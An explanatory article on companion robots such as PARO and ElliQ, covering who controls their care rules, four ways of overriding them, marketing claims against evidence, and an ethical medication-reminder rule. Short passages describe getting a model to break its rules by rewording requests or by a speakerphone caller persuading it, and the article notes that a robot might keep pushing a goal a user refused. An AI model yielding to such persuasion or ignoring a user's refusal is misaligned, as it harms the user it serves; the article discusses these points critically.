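# Companion robots built to care for people: what their care rules guarantee and who can override them

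## What a companion robot's care consists of, and four ways to override it

A companion robot is a physical device whose main purpose is to keep a person company through conversation, movement or touch. Many also do care tasks. In May 2026, WTOP, a news station in Washington, D.C., listed the usual ones for older users: reminders about meals and medicine, suggestions for light activity, music, conversation, and an app that lets relatives check in from afar. A companion app is a conversational AI without a robot body, usually on a phone, that a company sells as a friend, partner or confidant.

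The robots vary a good deal. PARO is a robotic baby seal, 57 cm long, with white fur, a heated body and a voice made from recordings of real harp seals, according to Robots Guide. According to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019), Takanori Shibata of AIST, a Japanese public research institute, has been developing animal-like therapy robots since 1993, and PARO went on sale in Japan in 2005. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, sits on a table and talks. According to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, it is about the size of a small lamp and has no face, but it swivels, nods and lights up. The Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a life-size humanoid with silicone skin, in June 2026. Owners cannot reprogram it. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, gave prices from 119,800 yuan (about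 US$17,650) to 990,000 yuan.

### Who buys them, and why

Some people buy a companion robot for themselves. An 88-year-old who has lived alone since his wife died a decade ago told Fortune (2026) that his ElliQ greets him in the morning and plays games with him. But often somebody else pays. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, has marketed it to family carers as well as to older adults since 2022. New York State piloted the robot that year, and Washington State followed in 2024. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, began paying for it in Washington in 2026. These dates come from *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026). Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics.

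Institutions also buy companion robots. Hospitals and care homes in about 30 countries have used PARO, and AIST reports that Medicare and private insurers in the United States reimburse prescribed PARO therapy. In *How large is China's companion robot market?* (2026), Li, Chen and Yu describe visiting a Shenzhen nursing home where robots recited poetry, led tai chi and played Chinese chess with residents.

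TrendForce's *Rising Demand for Caregiving and Emotional Support to Drive Humanoid Companion Robot* (2026) attributes demand to ageing populations, falling birth rates and more people living alone. It forecasts that the market for humanoid companions will reach US$1.1 billion by 2030. Cost is another reason for the demand. WTOP points out that a device is cheaper over time than a paid human companion and is available at any hour, but warns that a talkative device can fill in for a failing memory and so hide early dementia from the family.

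### Where the care sits

These buyers pay for a care orientation, meaning the goals, rules and character traits through which the maker intends a companion to act for its user's good. A care orientation need not involve language. In JETRO's *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, a developer explains that a person with dementia may hit PARO without meaning to, and that a cry from the robot might agitate that person further, so the priority is to keep the contact going. It is also not obvious what the user's good includes. In HRI Value Compass' *Connectedness*, part of a catalogue of values for robot designers, focus-group participants insist that robots should support people and not replace them. A maker who agrees might have the robot suggest phoning a friend, but one who wants users to have long conversations with the robot might not.

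In an invented example, Ruth is an 81-year-old widow who lives alone. Her daughter Anna bought her a talking tabletop robot that reminds her to drink a glass of water every two hours and texts Anna if Ruth fails to confirm three glasses in a row. Anna is the owner and Ruth is the user. Several layers of the product shape the reminder, even though it is one behaviour.

The deepest layer is the trained language model, which the maker usually licenses from another company, the model supplier. Training gives the model its general habits, such as caution about medical questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one supplier's approach. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI above the developer (here, the robot's maker) and the developer above the user. A small set of hard rules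 applies to everyone, and most of them are prohibitions, such as not contributing to physical harm. The rest are defaults that a developer or user can change. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 but kept the idea of firm boundaries set by the company. Anthropic, another supplier, distinguishes the same three parties but calls the developer the operator. No supplier has a hard rule about reminding people to drink water, so Ruth's reminder has to come from a higher layer.

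The system prompt comes next. It holds the standing instructions that the maker gives the model before the user speaks. Ruth's robot might have a page of them, telling the model to be cheerful, to encourage Ruth to drink fluids, never to pose as human and never to send Anna a false report. The maker can rewrite that page quickly and for every robot at once. The model usually follows the prompt, but the prompt is only text and can't force it to.

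For that reason, some makers add separate filters, programs that check what the user has said or what the model is about to say and step in if necessary. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report in *Negotiating independence* that ElliQ's filter is a custom model that intercepts medical advice and responds to signs of a mental health crisis with a legally approved script. Behind this filter is a last layer of hard-coded rules, written in ordinary program code that does the same thing every time. The two-hour timer in Ruth's robot would be code of this sort. It would go off at ten o'clock even if Ruth had just told the robot that she'd drunk a pint of water.

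No instruction can override the limits of a robot's hardware. Ruth's robot has no arms, so it cannot pour a drink or take one away, and it cannot tell whether she really drank. The U1 can walk across a flat floor but cannot use stairs or do chores, according to The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*.

The last part is a set of contracts. The supplier's usage rules bind the maker, and the maker's terms of sale bind the owner, for instance on subscription fees or what happens to recordings. The parties can enforce them only after the robot has spoken, through a refund, a closed account or a lawsuit.

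The parties can reach different layers. Products vary, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Party | What it can usually control | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training, hard rules, usage rules for makers | Could retire the model and so change how the robot talks |
| Maker | System prompt, filters, code, hardware, terms of sale | Decides which settings exist at all |
| Care institution | Which robots it admits, and settings agreed with the maker | None yet; a care home might fix quiet hours |
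| Owner | The account and the subscription | Anna can cancel the service |
| Family carer | Alerts and schedules in an app | Anna again, or a brother who shares the app |
| User | The conversation, the plug, and any settings open to voice commands | Ruth can say no |

### Four kinds of override

A person overrides the robot when they stop, refuse, reverse or change what its care orientation would have it do. People can override Ruth's reminder in four ways.

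When the robot suggests a glass of water at two o'clock and Ruth says no thanks, she is refusing. Refusing takes no skill or permission, and it leaves every rule in place, so the robot will try again at four. Ruth does not necessarily control the consequences. Some care companions alert a carer when the user misses a dose of medicine, and Ruth's robot texts Anna on the third refusal. Ruth can also refuse everything at once by unplugging the robot.

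If Ruth gets tired of this and wants reminders only at mealtimes, she can change a setting, provided the maker allows it. The change lasts until somebody reverses it. An adjustable setting is a behaviour that the maker lets the user, the owner or a carer change. A locked rule is one that the user cannot change by request or by any setting. If only Anna's phone has the app, the schedule is adjustable for Anna but, in practice, locked for Ruth.

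Someone can also order the robot to break a rule. Ruth has drunk nothing since breakfast and does not want a fuss, so she tells the robot to text Anna that she has had six glasses. The menus have no option for this, and the system prompt forbids it. Whether the robot obeys depends on the language model's training and on the filters. It also depends partly on chance, because a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Other people can try this too. Anna, the owner, might order the robot to tell her mother, falsely, that the doctor has phoned about the water, which would be against the interests of Ruth, the user.

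Finally, somebody can alter the software. Ruth's grandson gets into the device and deletes the code that texts Anna. This takes technical skill or the maker's cooperation, and it can remove rules that arguing with the robot would not change. The industry uses the term "secondary development" for owners or third parties programming new behaviours into a robot, and some makers rule it out. Makers routinely alter the software themselves, and an update can arrive overnight without anyone in the house agreeing to it.

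Should Ruth be able to do all four? A locked rule can protect her when she is confused or when a stranger on the phone is telling her what to say to the robot. But it can also be paternalistic, overruling or steering a competent person for her own good. The rule may also be wrong. Doctors often advise people with heart failure to limit their fluids, so if Ruth develops it, the reminder to drink becomes a hazard and someone needs to be able to stop it that day. It seems reasonable to let Ruth refuse any glass and set her own schedule, while the robot still refuses to make false reports. The grandson's case is harder because it depends on whether Ruth asked for his help.

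### Four senses of "guarantee"

A maker might promise that Ruth's robot will look after her. That promise could mean any of these:

- An advertising claim, which is whatever the maker tells buyers, such as "keeps Mum hydrated" on the box. UBTech claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, a figure that nobody had independently checked in real use by the time of ETV Bharat's *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Series To Bring Companion Robots Into Homes* (2026). Intuition Robotics reports that 93% of ElliQ users in its own survey said the robot helped reduce their loneliness. That is a statement about what customers told the seller, with no comparison group.
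- A design aim, meaning what the builders are trying to achieve. OpenAI is open about this with the Model Spec, which it describes as partly a target. Its models fall short, the company explains, because training lags behind the document, cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson.
- A tested property. Somebody tried the robot under stated conditions and counted. For Ruth's robot, one test would be how many of 1,000 scheduled reminders sounded. A much harder one would be whether people with the robot drink more than similar people without it.
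- A duty that someone can enforce, through a warranty, a consumer-protection law or the rules for medical devices. PARO is a class II medical device in the United States, so a regulator has a say in how the maker sells it. Even there, the public record is no proof of benefit: AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, the entry for PARO in a US government database, lists intended uses from pain to wandering, and no results.

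### What happened when researchers checked the claims

An advertising claim can pass a test and still differ greatly from the property tested. For *Promises, Promises*, Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) bought four social robots on the US market: Eilik (US$139), Miko 3 ($250), Vector 2.0 ($399) and Moxie ($800). Miko and Moxie are for children, the other two are for general buyers, and none is specifically for older adults. The researchers collected 174 claims from packaging, manuals and product pages. Of these, 109 described features, 28 concerned safety and compliance, 17 set out requirements such as Wi-Fi, and 20 promised outcomes or some general value to the buyer.

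The researchers then excluded claims they could not test by using the robots in a laboratory, including sweeping slogans and most of the compliance statements. They also excluded Vector's 33 claims because the robot did not work at all, which left 64. Starting in spring 2024, they spent at most a few minutes looking for evidence of each claim and were deliberately generous in judging it. They upheld 63 of the 64 (98%). The exception was a "secret adventure" that Miko was supposed to unlock after the child collected enough gems. The number required was not on the packaging, and the researchers could not trigger the adventure.

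The 98% result is good evidence that the advertised features existed, but weak evidence about care. Only two of the 20 outcome claims were among the 64. Both were about Moxie, and said that its mindfulness activities help children manage big feelings and that its daily affirmations build confidence. The researchers could confirm that Moxie offered the activities and affirmations, but not that children became calmer or more confident, because only the researchers were in the room. The study did not test Miko's advertised gains in speaking proficiency and physical activity after three months. By this standard, one spoken reminder from Ruth's robot would be enough to confirm that it "keeps Mum hydrated", without any check on whether she drank.

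The defunct robot also did not lower the score, because its claims had been dropped from the count. Its failure does appear in the 168 customer reviews from January to August 2024 that Gunawan and colleagues analysed. Eighteen Vector buyers, more than 60% of that robot's reviewers, could not use it at all. Across the four robots, 120 reviews contained some complaint and 102 some praise, though the researchers caution that unhappy customers are more likely to write reviews. One Vector owner got the robot working again with third-party open-source software. This is the most technical kind of override, and in this case it was the only way to get the advertised functions.

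Gunawan and colleagues note that consumer-protection regulators generally look at the overall impression a product makes on a buyer, which is a broader test than whether each listed feature exists. They add that enforcers have limited resources, so a new kind of product can go unexamined for some time.

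## ElliQ: a robot with a fixed character and negotiable goals

Intuition Robotics publishes the principles behind ElliQ, so readers can compare the company's promises with what the robot does in people's homes. The company designed ElliQ for people aged 60 and over who live alone or spend most of the day alone. The robot has a touch screen beside it and uses its camera and microphones to detect when the user is near. The Indian Express' *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot* reports that a few thousand have been shipped to older Americans since 2023. Non-profits and state health departments have supplied most of them.

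Customers lease ElliQ and never own it. Intuition Robotics charges a $249.99 enrolment fee and a monthly subscription, which starts at $40 according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The robot does not work without the subscription, and a customer who cancels and does not return it within 45 days owes $1,500.

### How ElliQ decides to speak

ElliQ starts about 60% of its interactions itself, whereas a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa mostly waits for a command. *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ’s core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025) attributes the figure to Dor Skuler, Intuition Robotics' co-founder and chief executive.

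The Indian Express describes Skuler explaining the mechanism to investors at a trade show. Before each attempt to engage the user, the software estimates how likely they are to respond, on a scale from 0 to 100 that Skuler calls the availability score. The score depends on sensor data, earlier conversations and the user's habits. If it is high, ElliQ speaks. If it is a little lower, the robot may shift on the table, pulse its light or put something on the screen, all of which the user can ignore without having to say no.

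Next the software chooses a subject. The company has given it a few dozen goals for the user's health, such as keeping the user rested, hydrated, medicated, mobile and in touch with other people. The software ranks these goals from moment to moment, picks one and looks for a memory to personalize the suggestion. It also checks the wording against safety guardrails. In Skuler's example, ElliQ asks about the stomach ache that kept the user awake earlier in the week, then offers coffee or breathing exercises.

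The availability score estimates whether a person will answer, not whether the interruption will help her. Any benefit has to come from the choice of goals and the rules on what ElliQ may say.

Those rules belong to a character that the company wrote with help from screenwriters, according to *Meet ElliQ, the robot who wants to keep Grandma company* (Zeitchik, 2022, The Washington Post). Skuler thinks of ElliQ as a teenage granddaughter, doting and slightly subservient. Its tone varies with the user, so it may tell more jokes to someone who laughs a lot and say less to a quiet person. In Japan the robot is quieter and more formal, according to i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness*. But users cannot swap the character for another, though many companion apps allow this.

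### The six principles

Skuler drafted a first set of ethical principles in 2016, before the company had a product, and the company has revised them since. Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI* carries the version of May 2026. It has six principles:

1. ElliQ will never misrepresent itself as human or try to deceive users about its nature. It will also be open about what it knows and what it can do.
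2. The AI should always act in the user's best interest, and any influence it has on behaviour should improve the user's wellbeing. Because people often follow its unprompted suggestions, the user's wishes should govern those suggestions "when possible". The company added this principle in 2026.
3. The company will never exploit the relationship to upsell products or services.
4. The AI should strengthen relationships between people and not replace them. ElliQ creates occasions for the user to be with others, and it limits how often it approaches the user each day.
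5. Users should have complete control of their personal data. ElliQ shares data only with explicit and specific permission, and the company makes sure that the user understands what she is agreeing to.
6. The AI should take account of who is in the room and be especially careful with sensitive matters such as medical details. ElliQ should not, for instance, bring up the user's medication in front of a guest.

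The guest example comes from a preprint by Berlinger and colleagues, which goes through the code line by line. Two of its authors, Skuler and the product lead Gili Ilan, work for ElliQ's maker, and two authors helped write the documents that the paper analyses. Because the paper is based on a close reading of those documents, it is a good guide to what the company intends, but the researchers did not test whether ElliQ behaves that way.

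Some of the promises are much firmer than others. One recorded conversation could show that ElliQ had broken its promise "never" to misrepresent itself as human. The AI also "should" act in the user's best interest, but people can disagree at length about whether it has.

Even the firm rule, the first principle, limits human-like behaviour without rejecting it, as Berlinger and colleagues put it. When a user says "I love you", ElliQ does not say it back. Zeitchik reported that it says it wishes it could understand emotion, or jokes about its processor overheating. Yet when firefighters in Washington State set up an ElliQ for Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow, the robot told her that it was thrilled to meet her and had been worried about arriving at the wrong house. A person can know that ElliQ is a machine and still believe that it worries about her. The code forbids deception about ElliQ's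 "nature", and whether that covers a pretended worry depends on how broadly one reads the word.

Skuler has written that the company preferred to have its engineers follow a code rather than answer to an internal "ethics police" with a veto over every feature. Outside review depends on how the robot reaches the user. Berlinger and colleagues note that the government agencies hosting the pilots reviewed ElliQ beforehand, but that a product a family buys directly is unlikely to go before any ethics committee.

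### How the company builds the character in

ElliQ now uses several large language models from outside suppliers. In January 2026, Oitzman and Demaitre described three layers of safety around these models. Suppose a user asks ElliQ whether she should double her blood-pressure tablets.

The first layer is the suppliers' own filters. They serve every kind of customer, so they may catch a dangerous answer but aren't tailored to ElliQ's users. The second is the company's own ethics model, the custom filter for medical advice. It suits ElliQ's users better, but it has to recognise a question as medical, and it might miss a mention of tablets halfway through a user's story about her sister. The last layer is a set of hard-coded rules, which the company calls "low-tech". They keep ElliQ supportive in manner and recognisable as an AI, but only in cases that somebody anticipated.

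Intuition Robotics also divides ElliQ's work among separate components that plan, generate responses and carry out actions, and it limits what each can do. Separate safeguards check responses and actions during and after generation and can stop a task. This separation is useful because language models can be persuaded. If a caller on speakerphone talks the model into agreeing to message a stranger, the action component still has to send the message, and it can have its own list of permitted contacts. It is not public whether ElliQ's action component has such a list. The company describes the whole arrangement in a few sentences and gives no failure rates.

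ElliQ can keep track of medicines, tell a carer that the user feels unwell and offer to set up a video call. One publicly known limit, reported by Berlinger and colleagues, is that it cannot access or manage financial data, even if the user asks. This locked rule guards against fraud, but it also stops a user with failing eyesight from getting ElliQ's help with an electricity bill. If the software has no connection to the user's bank, rewording a request will not get around the rule.

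Most of the other locked rules are in an internal document of May 2026, *ElliQ's persona & character*. According to Berlinger and colleagues, it details what ElliQ would never say or do, even at the user's request. It also covers users who start treating the robot as a person, whom ElliQ is to remind that it is a robot. The company has not published the document, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of these rules. Users therefore discover a locked rule when ElliQ applies it, and a family choosing a robot cannot read the list beforehand.

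The company can change ElliQ's character, but users cannot. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) state in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that the software changes every three to four weeks. The independent paper *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders cannot tell how ElliQ learns from its users, because the software is proprietary. The warranty excludes damage from unauthorised modification, so customers who try to alter ElliQ themselves risk losing their cover.

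### A daily walk, from proposal to refusal

ElliQ's goals are more negotiable than its character. Suppose Ruth, the 81-year-old from the earlier example, has an ElliQ, and her daughter Anna thinks her mother should walk every day.

Anna is Ruth's primary contact, whom Intuition Robotics calls the "Caregiver", so she has access to all of the caregiver app's features. She uses the app to enter a daily walk as a goal. Some descriptions of ElliQ give the impression that her entry alone sets the goal. The trade publication The Robot Report wrote that carers set goals that ElliQ then promotes in the home. The company's own press release, Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), also describes carers setting "personalized care goals" and doesn't mention the user's agreement.

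According to Berlinger and colleagues, ElliQ puts the carer's suggestion to the user and does not promote it until the user agrees. So the robot tells Ruth about the walk and asks whether she would like to take it on.

If Ruth agrees, the walk joins the other goals that the software ranks. ElliQ might raise it after breakfast, when she usually answers, and mention the neighbour's roses that she talked about on Sunday. On a wet morning she can say "not today" without giving up the goal. Real users often decline suggestions too. Susan Thoren, a 65-year-old in Florida, turned down an exercise video because she was off to church. Worrell declined a game and then a joke in her first days with the robot. Anthony Niemiec, the 88-year-old widower, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. The robot also has a physical mute button, according to Origo's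 *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

If Ruth turns down the goal, ElliQ should not promote it. Neither Berlinger and colleagues nor Oitzman and Demaitre explain whether Anna learns of the refusal, or whether she can enter the same goal next week and have the robot ask again. ElliQ might also suggest walking even after Ruth refuses, because staying mobile is one of the goals that the company builds in. Zeitchik reported that ElliQ would gently encourage a user who had become sedentary to take a walk. The software is supposed to learn what each user would rather not do, so perhaps the suggestions would become less frequent. But Ruth's refusal won't have much effect unless it applies to the company's goals as well as Anna's.

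This arrangement is close to what people involved in elder care say they want. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), every group the researchers consulted put a resident's autonomy ahead of care.

Accounts differ on clinicians' role in setting ElliQ's goals. Oitzman and Demaitre reported in January 2026 that the company does not impose goals on users, even when clinicians recommend them, and that users must consent before a goal is finalized. Berlinger and colleagues, including the company's chief executive, reported in August that once a user has connected ElliQ to healthcare professionals, those professionals set some of the goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. The trade site TechRound adds that doctors can adjust what health information ElliQ asks each patient for, and how often.

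Both accounts could be right if the user consents once, when she connects the robot to the clinic, and the clinic then fills in the details. That would be sensible for a prescription, since the dose shouldn't be negotiated with a robot. It is less clearly acceptable for other goals the clinic might add over the following year. Ruth would at least need to know how to withdraw her original consent, and it would help if the company published a list of goals that require new consent.

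Consent also depends on understanding. Intuition Robotics says it did not design ElliQ for people with severe cognitive impairment. However, one user AARP interviewed is a 63-year-old with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, and Washington's Medicaid programme offers the robot to adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Many of these adults can decide about a daily walk as well as anyone. Still, the company promises to check that users understand what they are agreeing to only when they share data, not when they agree to goals.

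### Where the promises come under strain

According to the code's introduction, users' benefit comes first and their wishes guide every decision. The two usually agree, but they nearly conflicted in a case Skuler described to AARP. A user kept telling ElliQ that she felt unwell, and the robot asked whether it could tell her contact person. She went to the emergency room, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had developed into potentially fatal sepsis.

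If she had said no, the data principle would have required ElliQ to keep quiet, while her best interest would seem to have required a phone call. Skuler says that "the robot doesn't do anything without a user's permission", so ElliQ would presumably have followed her wishes. This is defensible, and most doctors would do the same with a competent adult. But it means that ElliQ does not "always" act in the user's best interest, unless her best interest is whatever she wants. The words "when possible" in the second principle suggest that there are also exceptions in the other direction, which the company does not list. Skuler's statement is also too broad, because ElliQ starts 60% of its interactions and so does a good deal without asking first.

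The promise to limit daily approaches can be compared with published figures on how often ElliQ interacts with users. In January 2026 Skuler compared ElliQ with healthcare providers who are proud of contacting their patients once a month. "We do it 45 times a day," he told Oitzman and Demaitre. i24NEWS describes 45 as the average number of times a day that users interact with ElliQ. If that is right and the robot still starts about 60% of interactions, it makes roughly 27 successful approaches a day, or about one every 35 minutes over 16 waking hours. The total would be higher if the company doesn't count prompts that people ignore.

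Nobody outside the company can say whether this breaks the promise, because the code gives no number for the limit. Caps of five and 50 approaches a day would both be consistent with it. Broadbent and colleagues report that the prompting surprised or annoyed some of the older adults in the early programmes. The company presents high usage as a success, and its press release on Washington leads its results with an average of 60 interactions a day. Leading with that figure is hard to reconcile with how Berlinger and colleagues read the fourth principle. They take it to mean that it is ethically unsound for metrics and marketing to put interaction with an AI ahead of interaction with people.

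The company's advertising has a similar problem. Intuition Robotics' *The companion robot developed for aging loved ones* describes the robot as "a helping hand, not a replacement". On the same page, one customer calls ElliQ her best friend and says her day is not complete without it. Another says it became one of her closest friends within a month. A company worried about over-reliance might have looked into these two cases before using them to sell the product, though both customers may be happy and have many other friends.

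The ban on upselling is harder to judge. When ElliQ went on sale in March 2022, Zeitchik reported that it would make suggestions based on the company's commercial partners. If a user mentioned that her dog was ill, ElliQ might propose a vet service that had a deal with the company. The trade site Robotics 24/7 listed transport through Uber Health among the launch features, with grocery delivery and home services to follow. Strictly speaking, upselling means persuading a customer to buy more, and a vet for a sick dog may be exactly what she needs. But the third principle also includes a promise of companionship "free from commercial interests or ulterior motives". A recommendation that depends on a deal does not fit that promise, at least if the user doesn't know about the deal.

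The report is more than four years old, and the company may have dropped the practice. Berlinger and colleagues discuss the upselling promise but not the partnerships. The company could clear this up by saying whether ElliQ still recommends partners and, if so, whether it tells the user that they are partners.

Intuition Robotics tells customers that it shares information with relatives or carers only on the user's explicit instruction, and that users can ask ElliQ to forget things. But the robot now also gathers information through casual conversation. Oitzman and Demaitre describe how it can ask about a trip to the market and use the answer to score how well the person manages everyday tasks. Medicaid or a long-term care provider can receive the score. A user who agreed to this months earlier might not realise that a chat about shopping is part of an assessment. Broadbent and colleagues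 note that in the early programmes, users consented to the gathering of data and its sharing with partners through the privacy policy and terms of service. That falls well short of the "explicit and specific permission" in the current code. To keep its promise, the company would have to make ElliQ mention the score when the market comes up in conversation.

### What the loneliness figures rest on

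Intuition Robotics and the agencies that distribute its robot report very high satisfaction, in figures from several groups of users. Berlinger and colleagues date the Washington State pilot to 2024, but OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot* (2023) described it as already running in June 2023, with 20 rural participants.

| Group | Who answered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Users in 15 programmes, from Broadbent and colleagues | 173 of 278 people approached | 80% felt less lonely with the robot; 56% said it helped them connect with others |
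| New York pilot, early results | 107 people with at least 30 days' use | 95% reported less loneliness |
| New York programme in 2026, from Origo | Number unknown; over 900 people have received a robot | 88% reported a positive change in daily life |
| Washington pilot, from Intuition Robotics | Number unknown | 95% reported less loneliness |
| Company survey, from Oitzman and Demaitre | Number unknown | 93% said ElliQ helps reduce loneliness |

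None of these results were checked against a control group, which matters because people tend to get a companion robot at a bad time, such as the year after a husband's death, and many would feel somewhat better a year later without one. The programmes also provide other attention that might help, including home visits from technicians and a support line.

The survey of 173 users is the best documented, and Skuler, Ilan and their co-authors acknowledge several of its weaknesses. The people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who did not. In the worst case, where none of the 105 non-responders felt less lonely, the 80% would fall to about 50% of everyone approached, so the true figure could be some way below 80%. The survey also covers only people with at least 30 days of use, which leaves out anyone who returned the robot in the first two weeks. The team had ElliQ itself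 ask users the wellbeing questions, and a person who has come to think of the robot as a friend might not like to tell it that it has made no difference.

Two outlets reported New York's 95% figure differently. Fortune (2023) reported that 95% of users felt some reduction in loneliness, while The Robot Report wrote that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95%, which would mean almost eliminating it. Only the first version is plausible as a survey result, and it would include people who felt only very slightly less lonely. The figure is based on 107 people, fewer than one in seven of the more than 800 New Yorkers to whom the state's Office for the Aging had supplied the robot by the time of that article. Some of the 107 were also among the 173, so the two results are not independent.

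The Washington figures are the hardest to interpret. If the pilot still had 20 participants and all of them answered, 95% would be 19 people. According to the same press release, 43% felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of ElliQ's presence and its links to family and services. Perhaps participants were asked about loneliness in two different ways, but the company does not explain the gap between the two figures. It also reports that participants averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, which is fewer than one a day in total, out of 60 daily interactions. In the New York pilot, more than 75% of interactions were classed as related to wellbeing. The agencies must be counting different things, so it is hard to know how much of the contact is care and how much is trivia and jokes.

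Better studies are possible. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of another care robot, in which 30 older adults living alone had the robot and 30 did not. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. The review also describes a study of the Hyodol robot, where the apparent reductions in loneliness were not statistically significant. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* describes a randomised trial of social robots with older people living at home in Japan.

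Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare ElliQ with other treatments for loneliness. New York would be a good place to hold one, because its Office for the Aging already runs friendly-visitor programmes and telephone trees. It could offer some lonely people a robot and others a weekly visit. Someone other than the robot should ask both groups the same questions before and after.

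## When the person refuses medicine or asks for a drink

ElliQ's users have to agree to a goal before the robot promotes it, and Ruth can turn down a daily walk without much harm. Missing a pill can do more harm, and so can a glass of whisky if the person asking for it is an alcoholic who is too frail to fetch it herself. In both cases, the robot's designers have to decide how much weight to give the user's choice. Researchers have mostly studied this with prototypes and invented scenarios.

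### A reminder robot with an ethical rule

In *Robot Be Good* (2010), philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and computer scientist Michael Anderson describe how they programmed Nao, a small French-made humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Nao can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk about it and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor, if the patient won't take it.

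The doctor gives the robot five pieces of information about each drug:

- when the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could come from missing it
- how many hours that harm would take to develop
- the greatest benefit the patient could expect from it
- how many hours it would take to lose that benefit

The robot uses these to work out how far each possible action satisfies or violates three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties because each is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. Reminding a patient too often violates autonomy, and so does alerting the doctor too soon. The scores change as the hours pass, and the robot reminds the patient once doing so becomes better than staying quiet. It alerts the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

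To balance these duties, the Andersons had software infer a rule from cases in which ethicists agree on the right answer, rather than writing the rule themselves. In *GENETH*, they go through this process for a patient who has refused a drug, where the robot can either alert the overseer or leave the patient alone.

The software starts with no knowledge of ethics and treats alerting and leaving the patient alone as equally good. An ethicist then enters a case in which the patient will be harmed without the drug. The right action is to alert, so the software infers a duty to minimise harm. In the next case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is to leave the patient alone. Alerting would still do some good, so there must be a reason against it, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy as that reason.

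Then the ethicist enters a case involving a drug that would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and decides that the robot should send an alert. On the current scale, this case has the same scores as the comfort drug but the opposite answer. The software flags the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by giving benefit a wider scale. In the final case, a patient due for a comfort drug doesn't respond at all. The ethicist thinks somebody should know, which adds a duty to maintain interaction. After each case, the software tightens its rule just enough to exclude the wrong answers.

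In the finished version, every action has a score on each duty, from −1 to +1 for harm, autonomy and interaction, and from −2 to +2 for benefit. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty. The software subtracts the scores for leaving the patient alone from the scores for alerting. Alerting is the better action if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the difference for preventing harm is 1 or more
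- the difference for interaction is 1 or more
- the difference for benefit is 3 or more
- the differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit, −1 for autonomy and −1 for interaction, all at once

The long condition matters mostly when the software makes the reverse comparison and checks whether leaving the patient alone is better than alerting. The condition allows leaving the patient alone as long as this is not too much worse than alerting in terms of harm, benefit and contact.

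### A painkiller and a heart drug

Suppose Ruth takes a painkiller for a stiff knee and a drug for her heart, and one morning she refuses both.

The painkiller would make her slightly more comfortable. Alerting the doctor scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit, −1 on autonomy and 0 on interaction, since she has answered the robot. Leaving her alone scores 0, −1, +1 and 0 on the same measures. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives 0, +2, −2 and 0. This doesn't justify alerting the doctor, because the benefit difference is below 3 and the autonomy difference is too low for the long condition. Subtracting the first set from the second gives 0, −2, +2 and 0, which meets the long condition, so the robot accepts her refusal.

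Missing the heart drug would harm her. Alerting the doctor scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while leaving her alone scores −1 and +1. The harm difference is +2, and no autonomy score can outweigh a harm difference of 1 or more, so the robot alerts the doctor even though her autonomy has the same score as it did for the painkiller.

| What happens | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction | Robot's action |
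|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth refuses the painkiller | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | Leaves her alone |
| Ruth refuses the heart drug | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Alerts the doctor |
| Ruth refuses a drug that would clear debilitating symptoms | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 | Alerts the doctor |
| Ruth does not respond about the painkiller | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Alerts the doctor |

The doctor's time estimates determine how quickly the scores reach these values. Suppose the harm from missing the heart drug takes six hours to develop and, for simplicity, the scores change at a steady rate. After three hours they are +0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1. The robot could remind Ruth again during the morning and would alert the doctor at about eleven, halfway to the expected harm. If the software used only whole numbers, it might not alert the doctor until two in the afternoon, when the harm would already have occurred. With the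 painkiller, the benefit difference never gets above 2, so the robot would not report her however often she refused.

### Weak points in the reminder rule

How a robot responds to a refusal depends heavily on what the doctor enters about the drug. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a care-home robot that reminds a resident to take a drug meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he'll take it later, and the robot accepts this. But a doctor has indicated that without the drug he will soon be in a lot of pain. When he ignores a second reminder and still doesn't answer after the robot explains the problem, the robot tells a nurse, because his pain now counts as harm rather than a small loss of comfort. If an overcautious doctor entered every drug as preventing harm, the robot would report every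 refusal.

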